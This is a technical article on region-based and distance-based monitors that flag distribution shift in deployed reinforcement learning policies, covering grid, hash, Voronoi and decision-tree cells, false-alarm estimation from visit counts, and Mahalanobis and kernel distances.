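# Region-based monitors for detecting distribution shift in deployed reinforcement learning policies

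## What a region-based monitor is and what it should detect

A region-based monitor is a program that runs beside a trained decision-making system and raises an alarm when the system meets inputs unlike those in its training data. The monitor sorts inputs, or the activations they cause inside the system, into regions, and its builders mark the regions that familiar data reached. The systems discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. As Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues point out in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, a deep reinforcement learning system returns an action in any situation, even one entirely different from those in its training, so it needs some kind of monitoring.

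### The policy and its inputs

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, its full condition at that moment, and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a (the transition dynamics), and the agent receives a reward r. The policy is the trained function that picks the action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, normally below 1, once for every step of delay. One run from start to finish is an episode.

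The policy often receives only an observation, which is a partial and sometimes distorted version of the state. Haider and colleagues use the example of a driverless warehouse vehicle. The state would include the position of every shelf, worker and other robot, but the policy gets only what the vehicle's sensors return.

A policy's action affects its next input and all later ones, unlike a classifier's label for a photograph, which has no effect on the next photograph. This is why Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse trajectories instead of isolated inputs. A policy running normally stays within a restricted part of the space of states and actions, which they call its occupancy. The reference data, which are the shift-free data used to build a monitor, therefore cover that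 part and little else.

The same loop lets a small fault grow. In one simulated fault, Mittag and colleagues multiply every change of state by a constant, at most 2.5, and feed the result back into the simulator before the policy acts again. The policy responds to a state it would not otherwise have reached, its response leads to another such state, and the run ends up in parts of the state space that were never visited during training.

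### Map, record and rule

A region-based monitor consists of a map, a record and a rule. The map takes an input x and returns the region ρ(x) that contains it, or "none" if no region does. The record holds the number n of reference inputs that fell in each region, and a threshold m separates the familiar regions (n ≥ m) from the rest. The rule turns region membership into an alarm, and in its simplest form it fires at step t whenever ρ(x) for the current input is not a familiar region.

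Suppose a cart runs along a track and its policy receives the cart's position and velocity. Cutting each range into 20 intervals gives 400 cells, of which the reference data might reach 90. With m = 1, the monitor raises an alarm on any input in the other 310. With m = 5, it also raises an alarm in cells that the reference data reached fewer than five times, so it catches more novel inputs but raises more false alarms on runs without any shift. With either setting, the monitor cannot distinguish between inputs in the same cell.

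A monitor can have these parts without using a grid. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built two monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network is an object detector, not a policy, but the same construction applies to policies. The first monitor's map reduces an image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Its record is an interval for each number, fitted to the training images after removing extreme values. Its rule raises an alarm if any number falls outside its interval.

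Their second monitor uses activation vectors from the last layer before the network's output. It keeps only the vectors from correct detections, divides them into groups and encloses each group in a box. A new vector that falls outside every box triggers an alarm. Because the record excludes wrong detections, an input counts as familiar only if it resembles inputs the network handled correctly, which is a stricter standard than having occurred in training. The nearest equivalent for a policy would be a record that leaves out failed episodes.

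The cart's grid is a partition, meaning that its cells fill the space without overlapping. Every input falls in some cell, and an input is novel if its cell contains too few reference inputs. The boxes cover only the neighbourhood of the reference data, so an input is novel if it falls outside all of them. In a simple alarm, either form can work like the other, since one can delete the unfamiliar cells of a partition or treat everything outside the boxes as one more region. But the partition keeps information that the boxes lose, because it distinguishes one unfamiliar place from another and lets a rule detect that a policy visits familiar cells at unfamiliar rates.

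One weakness of covers is that a box can include space with no training data. The runway monitor's four intervals form a single four-dimensional box, so an image with ordinary brightness and an ordinary amount of edges passes even if no training image had that combination.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is a change, between training and deployment, in the process that generates the data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by where they originate. They start from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step and split it into factors:

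p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation. The factor p(s) stands alone only at the start of an episode, because each later state results from the previous step. Each factor has its own generating function, and a shift occurs when at least one of these functions changes.

The definition excludes some changes that look like shifts. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly change the observations, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes. A policy's own learning doesn't count as a shift either, even though it changes which states the policy visits.

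Wibowo and colleagues implemented all five kinds in a 30-by-30 gridworld, where an agent that perceives only its surroundings searches for a target among ten obstacles.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side; target and obstacles stay put |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
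| Reward mechanism | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |
| Observation mechanism | The agent receives the true local view | The same view arrives shifted by one cell along both axes, wrapping round at the edges |
| Policy implementation | The agent picks actions from unrounded network outputs | The agent picks actions from outputs rounded to a fixed step size |

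For a deployed policy that no longer learns, four of the five can move inputs into new regions. A new starting side can do this at the first step of an episode, unless the policy previously crossed that side on its way to the target. A shifted view also does this immediately if the regions are defined over observations, but if they are defined over true states, the agent visits the same regions until the policy starts to act differently. Moving obstacles create local views that never occurred in training, and a monitor whose regions divide only the agent's position could miss them. Rounding leaves the inputs unchanged until it changes which action the policy chooses, after which the agent may go somewhere new.

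The exception is the reward, since a frozen policy does not receive it as an input and changing it leaves the inputs the same. In the gridworld, the reward change could affect the agents' behaviour only because they were still learning. The success rate of DQN, one of the three learning algorithms tested, fell from about 0.96 before the change to 0.75 after it.

Even for the other four, detection is possible but not guaranteed, because some shifts leave the inputs in familiar regions. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which two changes hide each other. At first, the agent starts on the left in seven episodes out of ten, and a camera accurately reports which side it is on. Then the agent starts on the right in seven out of ten, and the camera begins to swap the two sides. The camera still reports "left" at the start of 70 per cent of episodes, so the observations may not reveal the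 shift until the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) makes a coarser distinction that suits region-based monitors well. In state-based out-of-distribution execution, the agent reaches a state that training covered too thinly. In environment-based out-of-distribution execution, the states are still familiar to the agent, but its actions no longer lead to the same next states. A region-based monitor can detect the first kind directly, but it can detect the second only if the changed transitions take the agent into unfamiliar states.

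Detectors that compare each transition with a learned model of the dynamics are better suited to detecting the second, but they can miss the first. Mittag and colleagues point out that an agent can end up in unfamiliar states where every transition is still perfectly predictable.

### Four questions that come apart

Whether an input is novel depends only on that input and the monitor's record, so an input can be novel even when there is no distribution shift. In Pendulum and LunarLander, two standard simulated control tasks, a trained policy rarely reaches high velocities, so Prashant and colleagues treat those states as out of distribution even in an unaltered environment. Haider and colleagues also allow for this by distinguishing the states the agent has explored (the known environment) from all the situations it could have met (the larger training environment).

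A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the inputs. One input is seldom enough to show a shift, since a rare state may occur by chance. A long run of ordinary states may also indicate a shift if their proportions are unusual.

A policy fails when it earns a low return or breaches a safety condition. A single poor action may do no harm if later ones correct it, so whether the policy will fail depends on what it does next. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) argue that monitors should predict failure rather than detect distribution shift, because shift does not always lead to failure and needless alarms can do harm. Over-cautious medical monitors, for example, have caused alarm fatigue and endangered patients. Lin and Lee propose predicting the system's path instead and checking the prediction against a written safety property. Their objection is a good one where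 someone can write such a property and the prediction stays accurate under shift, which they acknowledge it must. A region-based monitor needs neither the property nor the prediction, but its alarm is only indirect evidence of danger.

The last question is whether the system has left its operational design domain, the set of conditions its designers built it for. The term comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator has adapted it to machine learning. The domain comes from a specification rather than from data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the descriptions of the system and its environment together to define it.

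They illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it but outside what the model has learned. Training data can also include conditions outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images against the landing positions and angles in their specification, only about 64 per cent complied. A monitor built on the full set would have marked conditions the designers had ruled out as familiar, so the team removed the non-compliant images before training.

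Their experiment also measured how much the questions differ. The runway detector made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. One monitor checked the operational design domain, the four-interval monitor checked for novel images, and the box monitor checked for the detector's own failures. Alone, each caught errors on 4 to 5 per cent of the images. Together they caught 9.7 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent if there had been no overlap, so they were largely catching different errors. Together they also wrongly rejected 31.1 per cent of all images.

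Under artificial fog, all four answers differ. Dario and colleagues added fog to every test image at three strengths, which shifted the distribution by construction. At the strongest setting, the four-interval monitor flagged 94.7 per cent of the images as novel, up from 19.1 per cent without fog. The detector's error rate rose much less, from 20.2 to 29.3 per cent, and it still handled most of the flagged images correctly. The written definition of the operational design domain requires clear daylight without fog, so every foggy image lay outside it. Yet the monitor for that domain could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, which the fog left unchanged, so it would reject the same images with fog as without.

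## Dividing the state space into cells

A grid of 400 cells works for the cart because its state has only two variables. Policies with more variables, or with images as input, need cells that take less memory or adapt to the data. Alternatives to grids include hash codes, Voronoi cells and the leaves of a decision tree. Researchers developed the versions below for other purposes, such as verifying policies, making agents explore or explaining what a trained policy does. A monitor can reuse these cells, but it also needs a fixed record of reference data and an alarm rule, and some of the cells need other changes.

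### A grid of intervals

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a property, for example that a pole never tips past a given angle. This is difficult for a neural network whose input can take infinitely many values. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by rounding the state before the network receives it. The method divides the range of each state variable sᵢ, from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, into intervals of width dᵢ. A cell consists of one interval for every variable. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a position of 0.19 and a velocity of 0.01 might fall in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. The network receives these four endpoints instead of the two exact numbers, so it picks the same action everywhere in the cell.

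A monitor can use the same cells beside an ordinary policy that still receives the exact state. For each variable it computes

jᵢ = ⌊(sᵢ − Lᵢ) / dᵢ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and then looks up the list (j₁, …, jₙ) in a table of visit counts. This takes one subtraction and one division per variable, plus the lookup. The table only has to hold cells that the reference data reached, so its size depends on the data and not on the number of possible cells. Any cell missing from the table is unvisited. A state beyond the bounds has no cell at all, and the monitor should raise an alarm there too. Code that clips such values to the outermost interval would hide exactly the states that matter most.

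Jin and colleagues didn't count visits, so anyone building a monitor has to add the counts and the threshold m, and also choose the interval widths. Their grids for Mountain Car range from 25,200 cells to about 25 billion. The finest grid uses intervals of 0.00001 for position, which runs from −1.2 to 0.6, and 0.000001 for velocity, which runs from −0.07 to 0.07.

Fine grids can take a long time to verify. The verifier starts from the cells where an episode can begin, works out which cells the policy's action can lead to, and continues from those. For Mountain Car, it went through 1.3 million cells in about 19 minutes. For Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, it reached a preset cap of 10 million cells after more than four hours without completing the search. A monitor avoids this search because it looks up only one cell per step.

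A completed search would nevertheless be useful for monitoring. Jin and colleagues prove that the cells it finds contain every state the policy can reach, provided the modelled dynamics and starting states are right. A monitor that marked all of these cells as familiar would raise no false alarms while the model held, and any alarm would prove that something had departed from the model. The drawbacks are that someone must know the dynamics, and that the search also returns some cells the policy never enters, so the monitor would miss a shift that moved the policy into them.

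### Hash codes

Grids are hopeless for images. Cutting each pixel of a 52-by-52 image into just two intervals, dark and light, gives 2²⁷⁰⁴ cells. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, needed visit counts for inputs of this kind. They were working on how to make a learning agent try unfamiliar states, and they paid it an extra reward for entering states it had seldom visited:

r⁺(s) = β / √n(φ(s))

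Here φ(s) is the code of the cell that contains s, n is the number of visits to that cell so far, and β is a constant. By the hundredth visit the bonus is a tenth of what it was on the first.

The code comes from SimHash, a method that Moses Charikar described in 2002 for estimating how similar two items are:

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

The function g is an optional preprocessing step that turns the state into D numbers. A is a k-by-D matrix, which the builder fills once with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying A by the D numbers gives k results, and sgn keeps only their signs, so the code is a string of k bits. Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and its bit records which side of the plane the state lies on, so the cells are the wedges between the planes.

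The membership test takes k × D multiplications and a lookup. For the 52-by-52 images (D = 2,704) and 256-bit codes (k = 256) used in the Atari game experiments, that is about 692,000 multiplications per step. If a state's code never occurred in the reference data, its cell is unvisited.

Two states differ in a given bit only if that bit's random plane passes between them. If the angle between them is θ, this happens with probability θ/π, so they share all k bits of the code with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. Two states one degree apart share a 16-bit code 91 per cent of the time, a 256-bit code 24 per cent of the time and a 512-bit code 6 per cent of the time.

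Since only the angle counts, the length of the state vector makes no difference. For any positive number c,

sgn(A(cs)) = sgn(c · As) = sgn(As)

so a fault that doubles every sensor reading leaves the code unchanged, and a monitor that uses SimHash on raw states cannot detect it. The repair is to subtract the mean μ of the reference data first, which makes g(s) = s − μ. Suppose the cart's mean position is 2 and its mean velocity is 1, and the cart is at position 3 with velocity 1. The fault turns (3, 1) into (6, 2), which points in the same direction. After centring, the two states become (1, 0) and (4, 1), which are 14 degrees apart, and a 32-bit code then differs with a probability of about 93 per cent. Tang and colleagues did something similar when their agents read the game console's memory instead of the screen, since they rescaled the values from 0–255 to the range −1 to 1.

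Centring moves the tip of the wedges to μ but leaves them infinitely long. A state that moves straight away from μ therefore keeps the same code at any distance, so a monitor should also divide the distance from μ into intervals and add the interval to the code. Even with this change, SimHash is a poor choice for the cart, because k lines through one point divide a two-dimensional space into only 2k wedges. With 16 bits, only 32 of the 65,536 possible codes correspond to cells.

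The table of counts can become large, so Tang and colleagues tested a smaller one made of six arrays, each with about a million entries. To record a code, they divided it by a different prime number for each array and increased the entry given by the remainder. The code's count is the smallest of its six entries. An ordinary dictionary took 2.7 times as much computation for similar results. Different codes can share entries, so a count can be too high but never too low. A monitor may therefore treat an unvisited cell as visited, which causes missed detections but no extra false alarms. With N different codes stored in l arrays of p entries, the probability of this error for an unvisited cell is roughly (1 − e^(−N/p))ˡ. For a table the size of Tang and colleagues', it is below one in a million with 100,000 codes stored, but about 96 per cent with five million.

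The main change is which visits to count. Exploration counts grow throughout training, so they include states that early, less capable versions of the policy reached and states that the agent entered only for the bonus. A monitor that reused them would treat as familiar many states that the finished policy never visits. These counts may be acceptable for checking whether training ever covered a state. To detect a change in the deployed policy's surroundings, the builder should freeze the policy, run it in an environment without distribution shift, and start new counts.

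### Voronoi cells around stored points

A Voronoi partition is defined by stored points c₁, …, cₘ. Each cell contains the states that are closer to its own stored point than to any other, so finding a state's cell means finding the nearest stored point. A kd-tree, a data structure that sorts points by their coordinates, does this in average time that grows with the logarithm of m, but its advantage over checking every point shrinks rapidly as the number of state variables grows.

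Lee and Lau used such cells in 2004 so that learning methods based on tables could handle continuous states. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, use them for explanation. They replace a trained neural network with a set of linear formulas, one per cell, that a person can read. The algorithm decides where the cells go:

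1. Store the first state of the first episode as the only point, and give it a linear formula with arbitrary weights.
2. Run the trained policy for an episode. Assign each state to its nearest stored point, and train that point's formula to reproduce the policy's actions.
3. At regular intervals, go through the latest episode again and average each formula's error from the moment the path enters its cell. If the average exceeds a limit and the current state is far enough from the stored point, split the cell by storing the current state as a new point.
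4. At longer intervals, compare the formulas of neighbouring cells. If they are nearly the same, delete one of the two points, which merges the cells.
5. In the final iterations, leave the points alone and only train the formulas.

In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a unit square to a goal in one corner and has to avoid a square pit in the middle. One run on this task divided the state space into 13 cells, and a run on Mountain Car produced 32.

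The later version, presented in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026), also uses the policy's critic, a second network trained alongside the policy that estimates the return Q(s, a) to expect after taking action a in state s. The algorithm works on a fixed set of 100 recorded episodes. It trains the formulas, then looks in each cell for states that lie farther than a minimum spacing from the stored point. It uses the critic to estimate the value of the action the formula would take in each of these states, keeps the states with the lowest values, groups them into clusters and stores the cluster centres as new points. The 2025 algorithm splits a cell where the formula copies the policy badly, while the 2026 version aims to split where bad copying lowers the return, although a state where every action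 leads to a low return will also rank low.

The minimum spacing strongly affects the number of regions. In SimpleGoal, a spacing of 0.3 gave 9 regions and 0.6 gave 3. On BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot with 24 state variables, the algorithm averaged about 117 regions, while placing new points at random led to about 364. The smaller number is good for explanation but very coarse for a monitor, since cutting each of the 24 variables in half would give nearly 17 million cells.

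A more basic problem is that the rule "alarm in any unvisited cell" would almost never fire, because nearly every cell must contain a visited state. In the 2025 algorithm, every stored point is a state that the policy visited, so every cell contains at least one. In the 2026 version, each point is the centre of a cluster of visited states, and its cell will almost always contain some of them.

It also would not fire for a state far from all the data. Finitely many cells fill an infinite space, so some must be unbounded. If a broken position sensor in SimpleGoal reported (5, 5), far outside the square, the nearest of the 13 stored points that Deproost and colleagues list would be (0.824, 0.969). The state would fall in that point's cell, just as an ordinary state near the top right corner would.

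Giving each cell a maximum radius fixes this. For each stored point cₖ, the builder records the largest distance rₖ from that point to any reference state in its cell, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new state is farther away than rₖ. The algorithm measures distance by adding up the differences along each axis, so no two points in the unit square are more than 2 apart and no radius can exceed 2. The faulty reading is 8.2 from its stored point, so it raises an alarm. Using the 99th percentile of the distances instead of the largest keeps a few outliers from inflating the radius, but causes about one false alarm per hundred steps. Cells with only one or two reference states need a minimum radius, or the monitor will reject every new state in them that doesn't match those states.

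Adding radii turns the partition into a cover like the one the runway monitor's boxes formed. A monitor could also use the distance itself as a graded score, without comparing it to a limit.

Using the published cells unchanged in a monitor would cause two problems. One of the 13 stored points, (0.425, 0.568), lies inside the pit, so the monitor would treat a cell centred on a failure as familiar. In Mountain Car, the stored points are in raw units, with velocities spanning only 0.14 and positions spanning 1.8. If the algorithm measures distance in those units, the gap between the lowest and highest velocities counts the same as moving the car along about 8 per cent of its track. Dividing each variable by its spread in the reference data would correct this.

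### Leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree assigns each state to a leaf through a series of comparisons, such as "is the speed below 0.045?". Each comparison splits a region in two along one axis, so every leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and together the leaves fill the space. To find which box contains a state, the monitor follows the comparisons from the top of the tree. This takes about nine comparisons in a balanced tree with 450 leaves, regardless of the number of variables, but an unbalanced tree may need more.

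In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) grow such a tree to explain an agent from a record of its states, actions and rewards. The algorithm repeatedly picks the leaf with the most variation, weighted by the number of recorded states it holds, and looks for the cut that best separates states that differ in the agent's action, the return that followed and how the state changed in the next step. Growth stops at a set number of leaves. For a simulated lunar lander, they recorded 100,000 steps and chose a tree with 450 leaves, an average of 222 steps per leaf.

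Every cut has recorded states on both sides, so no leaf is empty, and "unvisited" has to give way to "sparsely visited". Bewley and Lawry compute a density for each leaf L that suits this purpose:

density(L) = n_L / ∏ᵢ [(uᵢ − lᵢ) / Rᵢ]

Here n_L is the number of recorded states in the leaf, lᵢ and uᵢ are its lower and upper bounds on variable i, and Rᵢ is the range of that variable across all the data. The denominator is the leaf's share of the total volume. If 10,000 states were spread evenly, every leaf would have a density of 10,000. A leaf with 20 states in a tenth of the volume has a density of only 200. In the paper's example of a car on a straight road, the densities showed that two of the policies spent most of their time in narrow arcs of position and speed, and another in a tight patch in the middle.

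Bewley and Lawry used the densities for plots. To turn them into a monitor, the builder can rank the leaves by density and mark them as unfamiliar, starting with the sparsest, until the marked leaves together hold, say, 1 per cent of the reference steps.

Trees share the problem of unbounded outer cells. A leaf has no upper bound on a variable if no comparison on the path to it limits that variable from above. Bewley and Lawry substitute the largest value in the data when they need a bound for their explanations. A monitor must also check this bound at run time, because otherwise a speed ten times higher than any in the data may fall in a high-density leaf.

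A leaf can also be partly empty. Nothing causes the algorithm to split a region in which the agent always takes the same action and gets the same result, even if all the recorded states are in one corner. The leaf's density is then an average over the crowded corner and the empty remainder, so a novel state in the empty part receives that average.

*Interpretable Anomaly Detection with Mondrian Pólya Forests on Data Streams* (Dickens, Meissner and colleagues, 2020) offers a way round this. Its trees detect anomalies in data and don't model a policy, so they ignore actions and rewards. The algorithm places each cut at random, but is more likely to cut along a variable that varies widely in that part of the tree. It then shrinks each side to the smallest box around its data and turns the leftover space into a separate leaf. These leftover leaves give "unvisited" a clear meaning again. The method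 assigns them a small probability that depends on their volume and the amount of data nearby, and averages the resulting densities over many random trees. It can also add and delete data points later, so a monitor could extend its record without starting again.

Trees built for explanation and the Voronoi cells of Deproost and colleagues thus share a defect when used as monitors. Their cells are small where the policy's behaviour is complicated and large where it is simple, mostly regardless of where the data are. The random trees follow the data more closely, but they would need testing on the states of a running policy.

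### How large the cells should be

A grid that divides each of six variables into ten intervals has a million cells. A log of 100,000 steps can cover at most a tenth of them, even if every step enters a new cell.

| Intervals per variable | Cells for six variables | Largest share that 100,000 steps can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 100% |
| 5 | 15,625 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 64,000,000 | 0.16% |

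A trained policy keeps to a small part of the state space, so some cells are expected to stay unvisited. Unvisited cells cause false alarms when the policy would have reached them in a longer log. Cells that are too large cause the monitor to miss shifts. With two intervals per variable, the reference data may well cover all 64 cells, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. Even with ten intervals, a sensor that reads too high by 2 per cent of its range moves only about a fifth of the states across a boundary on that variable, and most of these land in a neighbouring cell that the reference data also covers.

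People who divide the state space for other reasons face a similar choice. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, note that having few cells gives a learning algorithm an inaccurate picture of the task, while having many makes learning slow and computationally demanding. Jin and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse grid and refining it until the policy performs as well as one trained without cells. For Pendulum, in which the policy swings a rod upright, intervals of 0.01 worked about as well as 0.001. This procedure shows how much detail the policy needs, but not whether there are enough reference data to fill cells of that size.

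Tang and colleagues tested different code lengths on their Atari agents, and the results suggest what happens when cells are too coarse or too fine. On the game Frostbite, average scores were 3,326 with 16 bits, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512. They explain that 16 bits grouped together situations that differed in meaning, while 512 bits picked up trivial details of the image, so that every state seemed new. A monitor would miss shifts with the short code and raise constant alarms with the long one. The best length depends on the task, however, since 512 bits gave the highest score on the game Venture.

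Leaving out variables is often more effective than widening the intervals, because each variable removed from a ten-interval grid divides the number of cells by ten. However, there is a risk of leaving out the wrong one. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent must find its way through many rooms, Tang and colleagues designed a state code by hand from the agent's position, the room number and a few objects. When they added the positions of enemies, the average score fell from 5,661 to 1,672, because the agent could collect exploration bonuses by watching enemies move. Leaving out enemy positions would also give a monitor fewer false alarms, but the monitor could not detect that enemies had started to appear in new places.

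### Estimating false alarms from the counts

Tang and colleagues point out that visit counts imply a probability for each cell, n/N, where n is the number of visits to that cell and N is the total number of steps. This formula is too low for unvisited cells, because it gives them all probability zero even though a longer log would have reached more cells. It therefore wrongly implies that the rule "alarm in any unvisited cell" would never raise a false alarm. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, corrects the error using only the counts.

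Suppose that the N reference steps are independent of one another, and that a step without shift falls in cell j with probability pⱼ. All N steps miss cell j with probability (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ. A new step without shift raises a false alarm if it falls in a cell that they all missed, so the expected false alarm rate per step is

E[M_N] = Σⱼ pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ

Nobody knows the pⱼ, but anyone can count F₁, the number of cells with exactly one visit. Any of the N steps could be the one that reached cell j while the other N − 1 missed it, so the cell has exactly one visit with probability N pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all cells and dividing by N gives

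E[F₁] / N = Σⱼ pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹ = E[M_(N−1)]

The right-hand side is the expected false alarm rate of a monitor built from N − 1 steps. When the log is long, this monitor is practically the same as one built from N steps, so F₁/N estimates the false alarm rate.

Leaving out one step at a time gives the same result. A monitor built from all but one step of the log would raise an alarm on the missing step exactly when that step had been the only visit to its cell. If 2,000 cells have one visit each in a log of 100,000 steps, this happens for 2,000 of the steps, and the estimated false alarm rate is 2 per cent per step. At that rate, a policy that acts ten times a second would set off a false alarm every five seconds on average.

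The argument extends to a stricter threshold. If a cell needs m visits to count as familiar, a left-out step raises an alarm when its cell has at most m visits including its own. With F_r for the number of cells that have exactly r visits, the estimate becomes

(1·F₁ + 2·F₂ + … + m·F_m) / N

Suppose 2,000 cells have one visit, 800 have two, 500 have three, 350 have four and 300 have five. Increasing m from 1 to 5 then raises the estimated false alarm rate from 2 to 8 per cent.

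Grids and SimHash codes suit this calculation well because the designer can fix them without looking at the data. Voronoi points and tree leaves come from the data, so a step may have helped to create the cell it falls in. The designer should build these cells from one part of the log and count visits in another.

The assumption that steps are independent is a bigger problem, because it is false for almost any policy. A cart that enters a cell usually stays there for several steps. If every pass through a cell lasted five steps, no cell would have exactly one visit, and the estimate would be zero even if every episode went somewhere new. Leaving out one step doesn't make its cell look unvisited when the steps just before and after it are in the same cell and stay in the log. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and smaller time steps increase the error.

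Counting by episode largely solves this. The builder leaves out one whole episode at a time and checks which of its cells no other episode reached. Suppose the 100,000 steps come from 500 episodes of 200 steps, and 6,000 cells appear in only one episode each. These include the 2,000 cells visited once, and the other 4,000 average four visits each, so the 6,000 cells account for 18,000 steps. The estimated false alarm rate is then 18 per cent per step, nine times the earlier figure.

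The same count can be used to estimate the share of episodes with a false alarm, which is the rate an operator needs when the system will be stopped at the first alarm. If those 6,000 cells are spread over 300 of the 500 episodes, about 60 per cent of episodes without any shift would set off at least one alarm. A new episode should enter about 12 new cells on average (6,000 divided by 500). With a 60 per cent rate, the monitor would be unusable for that operator without larger cells, more data or a rule that waits for several alarms.

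Counting by episode leaves 500 independent units instead of a supposed 100,000, so the estimate is less precise, but the extra precision suggested by the step count was illusory. Episodes may also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a robot recorded all 500 on three days, with the same floor and lighting, the builder should leave out one day at a time. A policy that runs without a break has no episodes, so the builder has to cut its log into blocks long enough that the state at the end of a block depends very little on the state at its start.

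## Measuring distance from familiar data

Visit counts can't distinguish a state just outside a familiar cell from one far beyond all the data, since both fall in cells with no visits. A distance-based monitor can, because it computes a score d(x) that grows as the input x moves away from the reference data. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold t, so the familiar region is the set of inputs with d(x) ≤ t. The builder can shrink or enlarge this region by changing t, without defining new cells or recounting visits, and an alarm rule can treat a slight excess over t differently from a large one.

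The shape of the region depends on how the monitor measures the gap between two states and on which reference states it measures from.

### From pairs of states to a whole dataset

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

d₂(x, y) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The points within a distance t of y fill a circle in two dimensions and a ball in three. Manhattan distance adds up the differences along the axes:

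d₁(x, y) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Manhattan distance gives diamond-shaped regions with their corners on the axes. A state that is off by 1 in each of two variables is at the same Manhattan distance as one that is off by 2 in a single variable, but their Euclidean distances are 1.41 and 2, respectively. For bit strings, such as the on–off pattern of a network's units, the usual choice is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

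Measuring distance from the mean of the reference data takes little computation, but the region it marks as familiar can only be a single circle or diamond. If a robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor, its mean position is in the middle of the building, where it never goes, and the monitor would rate that spot as the most familiar.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by measuring from the closest reference state:

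d(x) = minᵢ d₂(x, xᵢ)

The familiar region is then a union of equal balls, one around each reference state, so it can fit ring-shaped data without covering the empty middle. A single stray state also gets a ball, so builders often use the distance to the k-th nearest reference state instead. With k = 5, a state counts as familiar only if at least five reference states are within the threshold. In a policy's log, those five often come from consecutive steps of one episode. Counting at most one neighbour per episode ensures that they come from five different episodes. The monitor must store all its reference states and search them at every step.

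A kernel turns distance into similarity. The most common is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, y) = exp( −d₂(x, y)² / (2h²) )

The similarity is 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 at a distance of h, 0.14 at 2h and 0.01 at 3h. With one reference state, a threshold on k gives the same circles as a threshold on Euclidean distance. With many, the monitor adds up their similarities, so several moderately close states can count as much as one very close state. Suitably rescaled, the sum is a kernel density estimate. The familiar region extends farther out where reference states are dense. It splits into separate regions around single states if h is very small, and becomes one smooth region that covers any holes if h is very large.

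### Correcting for spread and correlation

All these measures treat a difference of 0.5 alike in every variable, even if one of them varies a hundred times as much as another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. With μ for the mean of the reference data, the squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

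If the variables are uncorrelated, this means dividing each squared deviation by that variable's variance and adding up the results. Suppose a cart's position has variance 1 and its velocity has variance 0.01. A state displaced from the mean by 0.5 in both variables has

D² = 0.5²/1 + 0.5²/0.01 = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25

while a state displaced by 2 in position alone has D² = 2²/1 = 4. In Euclidean terms the displacement (2, 0) is almost three times as long as (0.5, 0.5). But a velocity 0.5 away from the mean is five standard deviations out, and a position 2 away is only two.

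If the data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives a threshold of t = 5.99, so the monitor accepts (2, 0) and raises an alarm at (0.5, 0.5). The familiar region is an ellipse that extends 2.45 from the mean in position and 0.245 in velocity.

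Correlation tilts the ellipse. If two variables each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, D² is 1.05 for the displacement (1, 1) but 20 for the equally long displacement (1, −1), because the variables normally rise and fall together. A box of intervals, like the runway monitor's, would treat both displacements alike. Mahalanobis distance can therefore detect ordinary values in an unusual combination, provided the usual combinations lie along a line.

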